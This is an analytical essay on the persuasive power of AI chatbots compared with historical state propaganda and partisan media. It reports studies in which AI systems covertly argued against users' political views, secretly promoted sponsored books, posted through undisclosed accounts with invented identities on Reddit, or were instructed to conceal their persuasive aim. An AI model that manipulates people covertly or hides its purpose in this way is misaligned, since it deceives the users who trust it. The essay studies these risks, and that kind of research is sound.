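*Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI was much less persuasive against conspiracy theories when it could not use evidence or reasoned counterargument. Among participants who had leaned towards believing the theory, 16.5 per cent ended up leaning against it when the AI argued normally, compared with 5.7 per cent under this restriction. Cutting the conversation to about half its length removed about a third of the claims but did not detectably weaken the effect. This fits poorly with the policy experiments, where claims and persuasion were closely linked. Possibly a believer needs only a good answer to the point that convinced her, and further claims add little.

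Even beliefs tied to a political identity weakened somewhat. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Conversations with an AI made them less confident in those claims, with no significant difference between replies tailored to their information and replies tailored to their values. The participants who had denied the 2020 result most strongly shifted the most. They also had the most room to shift, so this does not prove that they were the easiest to persuade, but it is evidence against the idea that a "psychological immune system" shuts out evidence against such beliefs.

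### An AI that waits for an opening

All these participants knew they were there to discuss a particular subject. In daily life, someone who wanted to influence people through an assistant would have to fit the persuasion around unrelated requests, such as those for recipes or help with spreadsheets. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested how well this works in a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject naturally came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

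Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users into an open argument about politics.

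The interpretation of the small effect depends heavily on how often the subject came up. Suppose the policy were a fuel tax and Nadia spent the eight weeks asking about brake pads, dinner and her holiday. The chatbot might have one natural chance to bring up the tax, or none. If a stealthy argument were as effective as an open one, fewer than one person in ten would have to encounter it to produce an average effect of 0.034 SD. If everyone encountered stealthy arguments many times, the same average would mean that they were very weak.

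Timing and space for evidence may also explain part of the gap. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of a remark the stealth chatbot made in the second week. An argument slipped into an answer about running costs also has less room for evidence than a conversation devoted to the argument.

Covert influence can have more effect when people come for advice on what the AI is promoting. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a conversational AI. The researchers secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in various ways. Persuasion by the AI made a large difference to which books people chose. Every conversation was about books, and few people have a settled conviction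 about which one to read next. A chatbot used to change someone's political views usually has neither of these advantages.

### Replies to campaign texts in 2026

American campaigns have also tested conversations with AI, though less rigorously, by using it to exchange text messages with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI", but he used the chatbots to reach more people. According to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a human usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers.

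Few voters reply to political texts from AI assistants. Before an election to Wisconsin's Supreme Court in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. A little over 10,000 of them, about 1 per cent, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Tadepalli cites one campaign for the November midterms with a reply rate of 1.7 per cent.

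Companies that sell the service give higher figures. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond. He also said the firm had sent two and a half million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages. Both statements could be true, because some people may have received several messages. He said that 10 to 20 per cent of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. If the Wisconsin rate is typical, one or two people in every thousand have a conversation at all like those in the experiments.

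If one in twenty of the people who replied in Wisconsin had changed their vote after a conversation, the campaign would have gained about 500 votes from 1.1 million people. The gain would have been small mostly because 99 per cent never answered, and it would be very little evidence of how easily they could have been persuaded.

Tadepalli also draws on the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of this spending and lost badly. They also did worse than the polls had predicted in important races, whereas one might expect effective persuasion to produce a late swing in their favour. These inferences are weak. The failure of AI-generated advertisements does not test whether conversations with AI change opinions. The spending was also not assigned at random, so the results cannot show how Republicans would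 have done without it. A gain of half a point would be easy to miss when the polls were off by about four points.

His evidence on foreign propaganda is more direct, but it also concerns reach. OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns using its models described five operations, none of which drew much of a real audience. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

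*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines comments that University of Zurich researchers posted through undisclosed AI accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The comments appeared on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people present an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts used invented identities and, in some cases, drew on profiles of the users they answered. Covert persuaders do better on a forum like this because people there already want to read opposing arguments, but they reach only people who have asked to be persuaded.

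### Resistance or inattention

Persuasion requires two things: a person has to receive the message and then accept it. Zaller separated these steps in his work on mass opinion, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, apply them to AI. As a rough approximation,

$$\text{average effect} = \text{share of people who receive the message} \times \text{average effect on those people}$$

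The average change in opinion can be small because few people received the message or because it had little effect on those who did. An unchanged opinion is some evidence of resistance only if the person received the message.

Kalla's trial suggests that inattention is the explanation, but does not prove it. Random assignment made the three groups alike at the start, so the people who barely moved during eight weeks of stealth persuasion would, on average, have moved by about 0.36 SD in an open conversation. Their views on the policy were therefore not fixed. The way the persuasion reached them, or failed to, protected their views, and a sufficiently direct conversation removed that protection.

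Tadepalli suggests that people who volunteer for such studies may hold their beliefs less strongly than others. That could inflate the results of survey experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues also accept that people who would avoid these conversations might respond differently. But differences between volunteers and other people cannot explain the gap in Kalla's trial, because everyone in it had volunteered.

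A defender of the resilience view could reply that ignoring a persuader is a way of screening messages. NPR interviewed Stefanie Party, a 44-year-old from Cleveland, who gets up to five political texts a day and says she has no idea who is on the other side. She distrusts the source, so she doesn't need to evaluate its arguments. This is a sensible use of vigilance, and some of the 99 per cent in Wisconsin probably reasoned as she did, while others were just busy. We can't tell the two groups apart from the reply rates, and in either case the protection depends on people being able to recognise and ignore an unwanted sender.

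An assistant that someone has chosen to use already has their attention, but it has to wait for a suitable subject to come up, and this seems to have limited the stealth chatbot. People already raise political subjects with chatbots, so Kalla's result is less reassuring if they do so often.

People who pay attention to an AI that offers plenty of evidence change their opinions substantially, as the theory of open vigilance predicts. Step 2 of the four-step argument therefore fails for these people, who matter most to it, and holds for the rest mainly because they are not listening. If opinions are stable because people ignore persuaders, that stability gives little support to the claim that people have a fixed core.

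But an opinion can change a lot without the values behind it changing. A man may oppose a cap on rents because he wants poor families to have homes and thinks a cap would discourage building. If a chatbot convinces him that it would not, he may go from 20 to 80 on the scale while caring about poor families exactly as before. Facts were important in these experiments, so this explanation is plausible for many of the shifts. Whether AI can also change people's moral judgements and how they rank their values is a separate question. And if the chatbot's evidence about building was false, the same values now lead him to support a policy that may harm the families he wants to help.

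### Warnings and knowledge of AI

If vigilance depends on noticing a speaker's motives, telling people about those motives should help them resist persuasion. Results so far are mixed. In *Just the Facts*, warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the AI's effect, and they still lowered their belief in a conspiracy theory by 9.1 points. The estimate is consistent with the warning modestly reducing persuasion or slightly increasing it, but not with it making people nearly immune.

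Disclosure reduced persuasion more when it revealed the chatbot's intent to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people in Britain talked with a chatbot presented as outreach from a campaign for a policy. The researchers compared a label based on the European Union's design for AI-generated content with a fuller version that quoted the chatbot's instructions. These specified the side it would argue for and the method it would use, and required it to conceal its aim.

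The two experiments may have had different results because people care less about whether someone is trying to persuade them than about whether he is being honest. A patient has no reason to discount a doctor's evidence just because he is urging her to stop smoking, but she would have one if she read that someone had told him to hide his purpose. The experiments also differed in their topics and samples, which could also explain the results.

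Labeling a speaker as AI may do little to make its messages less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research had not found such an effect. Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, so in some settings a label could even make them less guarded. Many of the people he asked thought that an AI could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance.

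Knowledge of AI looks more promising as a protection against persuasion, though the evidence is thin. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, in Science News, reports that people who are familiar with how AI models work are less easily persuaded by them, perhaps because they expect mistakes. This is weak evidence against Maynard's suggestion that sophisticated users are at greater risk. But these people may also differ from others in education or political knowledge, so teaching everyone how models work might not make them equally hard to sway.

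Both kinds of protection also work only if people recognise that someone is trying to influence them. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist who studies persuasion, gave Science News the example of someone who asks a chatbot about dinner and learns that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Kalla's results suggest that remarks like this have small effects on political views over eight weeks. A warning would do little to reduce these effects, since someone who wants a recipe has no particular reason to look for a political message in it.

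## What state propaganda did and did not change

Dictatorships can silence their opponents, print one message in every newspaper and teach it to children for years. No election campaign can do any of this. Campaign messages become much less persuasive once voters have heard the other side, so state propaganda is a good test of how persuasive a message can be when people hear only one side.

Researchers disagree about how well state propaganda has worked, partly because "propaganda works" can mean several things. A shopkeeper who hangs the leader's portrait in his window may sincerely admire the leader. He may dislike him but comply because he knows the party expects a portrait. Or he may find the whole cult ridiculous, but take the portraits in every other shop as a signal that a state able to arrange this is too strong to oppose. A dictator may be content with any of these, but only sincere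 belief would show that people had failed to resist persuasion.

### The sceptics' claim

Mercier thinks propaganda has rarely convinced people. Harkness (2020), a journalist who discussed *Not Born Yesterday* with him, reports his view that demagogues have generally succeeded by appealing to ideas people already held or by repression. He thinks their propaganda served more to signal power than to persuade.

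The historian Ian Kershaw reached a similar view of Nazi Germany. He thought scholars had too readily assumed that its propaganda succeeded. Germans could not speak freely to pollsters, so the evidence has to come from other sources. Kater's *How Popular was the Third Reich?*, a review of Kershaw's 1983 book on Bavaria, describes how historians began to study popular opinion through the regime's own reports on the public mood, written by the SS Security Service and regional officials. Officials had reasons to report enthusiasm whether or not they saw it, so the grumbling they recorded is probably better evidence than the enthusiasm.

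Kershaw found that propaganda worked well when it built on existing feelings, such as resentment of the Versailles treaty, fear of communism and a wish for a strong leader, but poorly against existing loyalties. Bavarian farmers kept trading with Jewish cattle dealers for years because the dealers gave them good terms. In April 1941 Bavaria's education minister ordered crucifixes removed from schools, but he gave up that August after parents petitioned, protested and kept their children at home. The same month, the bishop of Münster preached against the killing of disabled people, which was already causing widespread unease. Hitler soon halted the central programme, which had murdered about 70,000 people, although the killing continued less openly. Eight years of press control had not persuaded Catholics on either issue.

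There was no comparable protest against the persecution of the Jews. Kershaw thought most Bavarians were indifferent to it. Indifference was all the regime needed, so a state can do terrible things with very little persuasion.

Aldous Huxley anticipated Kershaw's conclusion in the 1930s, when he compared the propagandist to a man who channels a stream that is already flowing but digs in vain where there is no water. This idea is hard to refute afterwards, because one can nearly always find some earlier feeling that a successful message matched. A fair test needs a measure of what people thought before the propaganda began.

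### Hitler's campaign speeches

Hitler's speeches are the obvious place to look for strong persuasion. Lazarsfeld, a refugee, began his Ohio election study after seeing the influence Hitler seemed to have. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) tested whether the speeches won votes. They traced 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and March 1933. Total attendance was at least 4.5 million. The Nazi vote share rose from less than 3 per cent in 1928 to more than 37 per cent in July 1932.

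Mass unemployment arrived in the same years, so the timing alone proves little. Comparing places is also tricky, because Hitler did not choose his stops at random. He favoured populous areas, where his party tended to do worse, and in 1932 he began to fly, which made towns near an airfield easier to reach. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely each of about 1,000 counties was to get a visit. They paired visited counties with unvisited ones that had been about equally likely to get one, and compared the change in the Nazi vote $V$ between two elections:

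$$\text{effect} = (V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}})_{\text{visited}} - (V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}})_{\text{unvisited}}$$

Selb and Munzert treated a county as visited if its main town lay within ten kilometres of a Hitler speech. They did not use the counties just beyond that distance for comparison, since people there might have travelled to hear him. If the Nazi vote rose from 15 to 30 per cent in the visited counties and from 15 to 29.5 per cent in the unvisited counties paired with them, the visits would have added half a percentage point.

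Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's visits lay within one percentage point of zero, and hardly any were statistically distinguishable from it. Places he visited three times or more did not differ systematically from places he visited once, nor did places with huge crowds from those with small ones. The estimate for July 1932, when the party made its greatest advance, was negative. In 1930 his visits appeared to lower turnout by 2.4 points, which seemed to hurt the communists most. Selb and Munzert connect the lower turnout with the violence around Nazi events, which may have intimidated opponents into staying home without changing their minds.

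Hitler's speeches did win votes in the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Hindenburg limited the campaign to six days and stayed out of it himself, while Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances. One side was therefore campaigning almost alone, as happens when American campaigns contact voters early. IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise* reports a gain of one to two percentage points where he held rallies, far too little to beat Hindenburg.

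A comparison between counties can detect only what a visit from Hitler added to the rest of the party's campaign. If his fame as a speaker won votes equally in every county, the comparison would not show it. Selb and Munzert think this national effect was limited, because the party had little access to public radio, its own national paper sold poorly and most newspapers were regional. Other Nazi methods may have worked better. Mass marches through Hamburg before Hitler took power raised the party's vote on average, although some neighbourhoods turned against the party afterwards.

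### Radio before and after the takeover

Radio gives a cleaner test, because the Nazis' opponents used the same stations before the Nazis did. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with better and worse estimated reception.

While the Weimar government controlled the political news, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the stations began to broadcast for him. By the election of 5 March, Nazi support was growing faster in places with radio. Stormtroopers were attacking opponents in those weeks, but they also attacked them in places with poor reception, so the violence does not easily explain the difference. Radio changed how people voted within about five weeks after the Nazis took control of it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that mass media barely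 matter.

It is less clear that the listeners came to believe what they heard. They also learned from the broadcasts who now ran the country. Adena and colleagues found that radio helped the party recruit members while it was establishing its dictatorship. But many Germans joined then because membership had become good for their careers.

Once the regime was secure, radio incited antisemitic acts and led ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The effect was strongest where antisemitism had historically been high. Where it had been low, people committed fewer such acts than they would have without radio. This supports Kershaw's rule much better than a list of successes and failures does, because the measure of earlier opinion does not depend on the propaganda's results. The finding also goes beyond the rule, because the broadcasts backfired in some places rather than just failing.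 Backfire is rare in experiments on facts, so one possibility is that listeners in these places learned more from the broadcasts about the regime than about Jews, and disliked what they learned.

### Children who grew up under the regime

Adults had already formed opinions when they heard Nazi propaganda, but their children encountered it throughout the school curriculum and again in the Hitler Youth, where 45 of the 105 pages in the official training handbook covered racial ideology. Alfons Heck, who later held a high rank in the organization, recalled that at five and six he and his friends swallowed their nationalist instruction "as naturally as our morning milk".

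In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects of that indoctrination in surveys from 1996 and 2006, which covered about 5,300 respondents of German descent in 264 towns and cities. The surveys asked, for example, how people would feel about a Jewish neighbour and whether Jews should have equal rights. Voigtländer and Voth counted respondents as committed antisemites if they strongly agreed with all three of these claims: that Jews have too much influence in the world, that Jews share the blame for their own persecution, and that Jews exploit their status as victims.

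About 4 per cent of the whole sample met this definition, compared with about 10 per cent of those born in the 1930s. After adjustment for education and other characteristics, people born in that decade were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than everyone else. Their average view of Jews was also 0.35 points more hostile on a scale from 1 to 7. Old age cannot explain the difference, because people born earlier were less extreme.

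Germans born in the 1920s had grown up with the same teaching, and their average views were also more hostile. But the men were no more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because so many of the fanatics volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties. Fewer men of that age had survived in the places with the most antisemitic activity, and women born in the 1920s, who had not gone to the front, were more likely to be committed antisemites.

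The share of votes that antisemitic parties won between 1890 and 1912 is a measure of local opinion before the Nazis. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, the proportion of committed antisemites was about 0.4 points higher among people born outside the 1930s, an increase too small to distinguish from zero, and about 4.4 points higher among those born in the 1930s. Nazi teaching was therefore much more effective where it agreed with what parents and neighbours already thought.

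Nazi indoctrination of children did not depend on existing local support for antisemitism. Even where the old antisemitic parties had won no votes, people born in the 1930s were about four percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites. The result was similar when Voigtländer and Voth excluded towns where no such party had run. Radio propaganda, by contrast, had backfired in places without a history of prejudice. Kershaw's rule that propaganda works best when it builds on existing beliefs seems to hold better for adults than for children, who had fewer beliefs to test the message against.

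The case for schooling in particular is indirect. Voigtländer and Voth checked whether the number of radio subscribers, cinema seats or party members per head predicted the extra antisemitism of these children, and none of them did. That left school and the Hitler Youth as possible explanations. Both were universal, so there is no town without them for comparison. Children of the 1930s also lived through bombing, flight and occupation, which could have affected their later views. However, to explain the extra antisemitism, these hardships would have had to make them hostile to Jews in particular, and most of all in towns that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914.

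The effect outlasted the regime by more than fifty years, in a country whose schools, courts and newspapers had condemned Nazism for most of that time. It also spread to Germans born after 1945, who were more antisemitic in towns where Nazi teaching had been most successful. This was true even of those born after 1975, and the towns' earlier voting does not fully explain it. Still, about nine in ten people who grew up under the regime did not meet the strict definition, and many probably held much milder views than their teachers had intended.

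### Rwanda's radio and the people who killed

In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda organized the murder of at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. The radio station RTLM, which had close ties to the extremists, called Tutsi cockroaches and urged listeners to take part. RTLM became the standard example of media driving people to murder.

In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether broadcasts by the radio station RTLM increased participation in the Rwandan genocide. Hills blocked the signal to some villages, so he compared villages that could receive RTLM with similar villages that could not. He measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted for the violence. He estimated that the station was responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 per cent of the total. Much of its effect was indirect, because reception in one village increased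 killing by militias in nearby villages. This spillover accounted for more of the militia violence than direct listening did.

The political scientist Scott Straus had argued in 2007 that the station's importance was greatly exaggerated. Its signal did not reach much of the countryside, and in many areas the timing of the broadcasts did not match the start of the violence. Straus also interviewed convicted perpetrators, who mostly described local leaders and groups of men coming to the door and telling them to join in. Many said they had feared what would happen if they refused. He accepted that the radio emboldened hardliners and helped them coordinate.

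The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because if the broadcasts caused 10 per cent of the participation, other causes explain the remaining 90 per cent. Prosecution figures also measure actions rather than beliefs. A farmer who joined a militia after hearing RTLM may have come to believe that his Tutsi neighbours were dangerous. He may equally have learned that the authorities wanted the killing, that nobody would punish him for it and that other men were already taking part. The spillovers into neighbouring villages fit this second explanation well, since people there had not heard the broadcasts themselves.

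A later experiment in Rwanda measured beliefs and behaviour separately. Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) randomly assigned communities to listen for a year to a radio soap opera about reconciliation or to one about health. The reconciliation programme did little to change listeners' personal beliefs about prejudice and violence, but it changed what they thought other people expected of them, on matters such as marriage between groups, and made them more willing to disagree openly and to cooperate. The message was the opposite of RTLM's and came from a charity after the war, so the comparison is loose. But the experiment shows that a broadcast can change behaviour without changing private beliefs much.

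### China's new textbooks

The best evidence on political schooling in a present-day dictatorship comes from China. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced new high-school textbooks in stages, by groups of provinces, with the stated aim of changing students' political views, so students who entered high school in the same year had different books depending on where they lived. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and his colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared those who had used the new books with those who had used the old ones, allowing for general differences between provinces and years.

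The new textbooks often had the effect the government wanted. Students who had used them had a higher opinion of China's system of government, were more likely to see it as democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The government was less successful at changing their views on the environment and ethnic minorities, and the evidence that students behaved differently was mixed. The students were among the country's ablest, were old enough to question a textbook and had other sources of information at a leading university.

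Students might have repeated the new official answers from the new books in a survey without believing them. Unlike general caution, this could explain the result, because students with the old books lived under the same government and answered the same questions but had not been taught those answers.

People may hide their views in such surveys, so Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) used list experiments to estimate how much they hide. In a list experiment, half the participants see a few harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as one supporting the Communist Party. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60 per cent must agree with the sensitive one, though nobody can tell which individuals do. When asked directly, more than 90 per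 cent of the Chinese participants supported the party. In the list experiments, between 50 and 70 per cent did. A good deal of apparent belief was therefore compliance, but even the lower figure leaves a lot of sincere support. The experiments do not show how much of that support propaganda created, since China's enormous economic growth could also have produced some of it.

Some of the students' beliefs also depended on what they had not read. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting past internet censorship. Access alone had almost no effect, because most students did not use it to read foreign political news. Students who were also encouraged to read it, partly through quizzes with small rewards, kept reading after the rewards stopped, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed substantially. They had been through years of political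 education and still responded to new information. The censorship had worked mostly because students were not looking for other information.

### Propaganda that nobody needs to believe

*Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), by the political scientist Haifeng Huang, offers an explanation for why governments would spend so much on plainly absurd messages if people often see through them. A government that can fill every classroom and television channel with slogans must have money, organization and obedient officials. Citizens who believe none of the slogans can still correctly infer that opposing the government would be dangerous.

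Huang tested this on Chinese university students. Those with more exposure to political education were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it strong enough to keep control and less willing to protest. In later experiments, he found that heavy-handed messages, which he calls "hard propaganda", could lower people's opinion of the government while making them less willing to protest. His results conflict less with Cantoni's than they seem to, because Cantoni and colleagues studied a particular set of carefully rewritten textbooks, whereas Huang looked at how much ordinary propaganda students had encountered.

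This matters for step 1 of the four-step argument because the inference about the state's strength is reasonable. Even a listener with excellent epistemic vigilance would make it and stay at home. *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda* gives hard propaganda as a counterexample to the common view that propaganda must create or exploit irrationality.

Citizens also signal their loyalty. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier discusses a North Korean official who announced that Kim Jong Un could teleport. Everyone around a dictator has reason to flatter him, so ordinary praise doesn't prove loyalty. An official who says something ridiculous shows more loyalty because he makes himself look foolish to everybody else. The political scientist Xavier Márquez calls this "flattery inflation". Mercier admits that the explanation is hypothetical, but he doubts that the official would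 have stayed calm if he had seen Kim vanish.

Signalling and compliance explain why people in a dictatorship can seem thoroughly persuaded and then drop the official opinions soon after it falls. They cannot explain the antisemitism that Voigtländer and Voth measured, because by 1996 the Nazi state had been gone for half a century and anyone who repeated its views to an interviewer was contradicting official opinion.

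### East Germans after reunification

East Germany allows a similar test, since its government also disappeared. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private individuals should be responsible for people's financial security in unemployment, sickness and old age. East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to say the state, even after accounting for their lower incomes. An answer to this question is closer to a value than a vote for a candidate is, because it reflects a general idea of what people owe one another.

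The difference was larger among older East Germans, who had lived under communism for longer. This would be surprising if political influence worked only on the young. But besides spreading propaganda, the state had provided jobs, housing and nurseries for forty years, and people may have come to expect these from experience, without believing anything the party told them. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln could not separate the effect of propaganda from that of being used to such a state.

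They also found that the two halves of the country were growing more alike, and estimated that the difference would disappear within one or two generations. They attributed about a third of the expected change to younger people replacing older ones who died, and the rest to individuals changing their views. People who had spent decades under one system were still adjusting to another in middle age, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adult values are fixed.

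Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) pointed out a weakness in all comparisons of East and West Germans. The two parts of Germany already differed before the war, when the east had a larger working class and in some respects different political traditions. Millions of people left for the west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those with the strongest objections to communism had the most reason to go. Some of the gap that researchers found after 1990 therefore reflects prewar differences and migration. This casts more doubt on the size of the original gap than on the evidence that it was closing.

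### Settled adults and the young

State propaganda has a weak record of turning adults against things they already care about. Bavarian Catholics kept their crucifixes, and antisemitic broadcasts backfired where there was little antisemitism already. Its record with adults is not weak in general, since they did respond to radio in early 1933, though they may have been responding as much to the new government's power as to its arguments. The effects on young people are stronger evidence that propaganda changed beliefs, particularly in Germany, where those effects outlasted the state that produced them.

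Schools may have changed people more than rallies did for reasons other than the age of the audience. School lasts for years, and pupils know their teachers, have to attend, and must learn the official view well enough to pass exams. Adults treated the same way might change too, and the evidence from older East Germans suggests that long exposure to a system matters at any age. The closest to a fair comparison is within Nazi Germany, where people of all ages lived under the same regime for twelve years and those who were children at the time ended up the most antisemitic. This comparison is still rough, because few people who had been adults in 1933 were alive to answer questions in 1996.

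This is a problem for step 3, which holds that most of people's values do not come from persuaders. A school that teaches racial hatred is a persuader by any ordinary standard, and some of its pupils kept what it taught them for life. As with Ines, their later resistance is weak evidence of where their values came from. The committed antisemites in the 1996 survey had heard the opposite message from nearly every public institution since their teens or earlier, and had rejected it. If resistance were enough to identify a stable core, the antisemitism taught in Nazi schools would be part of theirs.

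## Whether small effects add up over years

Children in Nazi schools heard the same message in hundreds of lessons, and probably no single lesson made any of them an antisemite. Television and AI assistants also reach people in small doses over a long time. The effects can become large only if part of each dose's effect remains when the next one arrives, and the slow-influence view depends on this happening.

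### Two ways of fading

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters. Suppose an AI assistant moves its users' opinion on some question by 0.5 points out of 100 every month, always in the same direction, and 40 per cent of each push remains a month later. (After talking with GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the effect for a month.)

If the decay is steady, each push loses 60 per cent of whatever is left of it every month. Just after the latest push, a user still has all of that one, 40 per cent of the previous one, 16 per cent of the one before that, and so on:

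$$0.5 \times (1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.4} \approx 0.83$$

The total never exceeds 0.83 points, however many years this goes on. If the pushes stopped, almost nothing would be left after six months.

Now suppose that a tenth of each push, or 0.05 points, is permanent and only the other 0.45 fades. For the same 0.2 points to remain after one month, the fading part has to shrink from 0.45 to 0.15, which is a third of its size. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the total after ten years, or 120 pushes, is

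$$120 \times 0.05 + \frac{0.45}{1 - \tfrac{1}{3}} = 6 + 0.675 \approx 6.7$$

| Number of monthly pushes | Total with steady decay | Total if a tenth is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| 120 | 0.8 | 6.7 |

A survey one month after a single push cannot distinguish steady decay from decay that leaves a tenth of the effect permanent, because 0.2 points remain in both cases. An eight-week trial, the length of Kalla's stealth chatbot trial, could not distinguish them either, because the total effects would still be equal after two pushes. Six months after a single push, 0.002 points would remain with steady decay and about 0.05 if a tenth were permanent. But if opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple experiment would need about four million people in each group to detect 0.05 points reliably.

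Larger effects are easier to track over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human experts, the AI moved people 12.9 points, and 1.9 points remained five to ten months later. Steady decay at the rate in the example would have left about 0.1 points after five months, so part of the effect seems to last much longer than a one-month figure would suggest. That part may still be fading, though, and people who answer a survey months later may be unusual.

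### Hearing it again

The calculation also assumes that the hundredth push works as well as the first. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* tested this with 2,588 people, who received either one or three messages about climate change. One week later, 83 per cent of the effect remained among those who received three messages, compared with 32 per cent among those who received one. But three messages did not persuade people any further than one. After eight weeks the two groups were level, with 6 to 8 per cent of people still persuaded.

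In this case, repetition helped people remember a message but did not add to its effect. If that is generally true, hearing the same argument for ten years would change people's views about as much as the first few hearings did. A source that kept presenting new arguments might change their views more.

Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, tried to measure accumulation directly. In each of two surveys a week apart, participants read an article in the style of Fox News against legalizing marijuana, one in the style of its liberal rival MSNBC in favour, or one about grocery shopping. A single Fox article still had an effect in a later, third survey. But the results showed almost nothing about whether two articles did more than one, because the estimated effect of two Fox articles ranged from about −5 to nearly 6 times the effect of a single article. The researchers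 calculated that even the simplest adequate experiment would need 12,146 people if the second article worked as well as the first, and more if it worked less well.

Researchers can't run an experiment that controls which articles people read for ten years, so they have looked for places where a TV channel arrived earlier or attracted more viewers for reasons unrelated to what people there already thought.

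### Fox News, town by town

The conservative Fox News Channel began broadcasting in October 1996. American cable companies had limited channel space and signed with Fox at different times, so neighbouring towns often got it in different years. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used these differences to study 9,256 towns. They compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns that had Fox by 2000 and in towns that did not.

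The comparison would be misleading if Fox had gone to towns that were already becoming more conservative. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore looked at earlier elections. Towns that later got Fox had not moved towards the Republicans any faster than other towns between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996.

Fox raised the Republican share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The effect on people who watched it must have been larger, because most people in these towns did not. To estimate it, DellaVigna and Kaplan divided the effect on the vote by the extra audience that cable access produced, with a small correction for turnout. In one version, the vote moved by 0.42 points and the audience grew by 12.7 per cent of the town:

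$$1.024 \times \frac{0.42}{12.7} \approx 3.4\%$$

By this estimate, Fox convinced about one in 30 viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican. The estimate counts anyone who remembered watching the channel in the past week as a viewer. If only people who had watched for at least half an hour count, the figure rises to 11.6 per cent, because the same votes came from far fewer viewers. Across all the methods, the estimates range from 3 to 28 per cent.

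Republicans also gained in Senate races, most of which Fox News did not cover directly, so the channel seems to have done more than raise support for George W. Bush. Part of its effect came from getting more conservatives to vote. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which fits evidence from campaigns that competing messages weaken each other.

DellaVigna and Kaplan considered whether viewers were learning rationally. A viewer who doesn't know how partisan a new channel is may reasonably take its praise of Bush as some evidence in his favour. She should discount that praise once she notices the slant, so the effect should shrink over time, but it was no smaller in 2004 than in 2000. This is some evidence against step 1, which relies on people noticing what a speaker has to gain, though the effect could also have lasted because Fox kept giving viewers facts they had not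 heard elsewhere.

The original estimates were probably too high. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found that nearly 40 per cent of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox on cable actually had it. With better data, the effect was 0.26 to 0.36 points.

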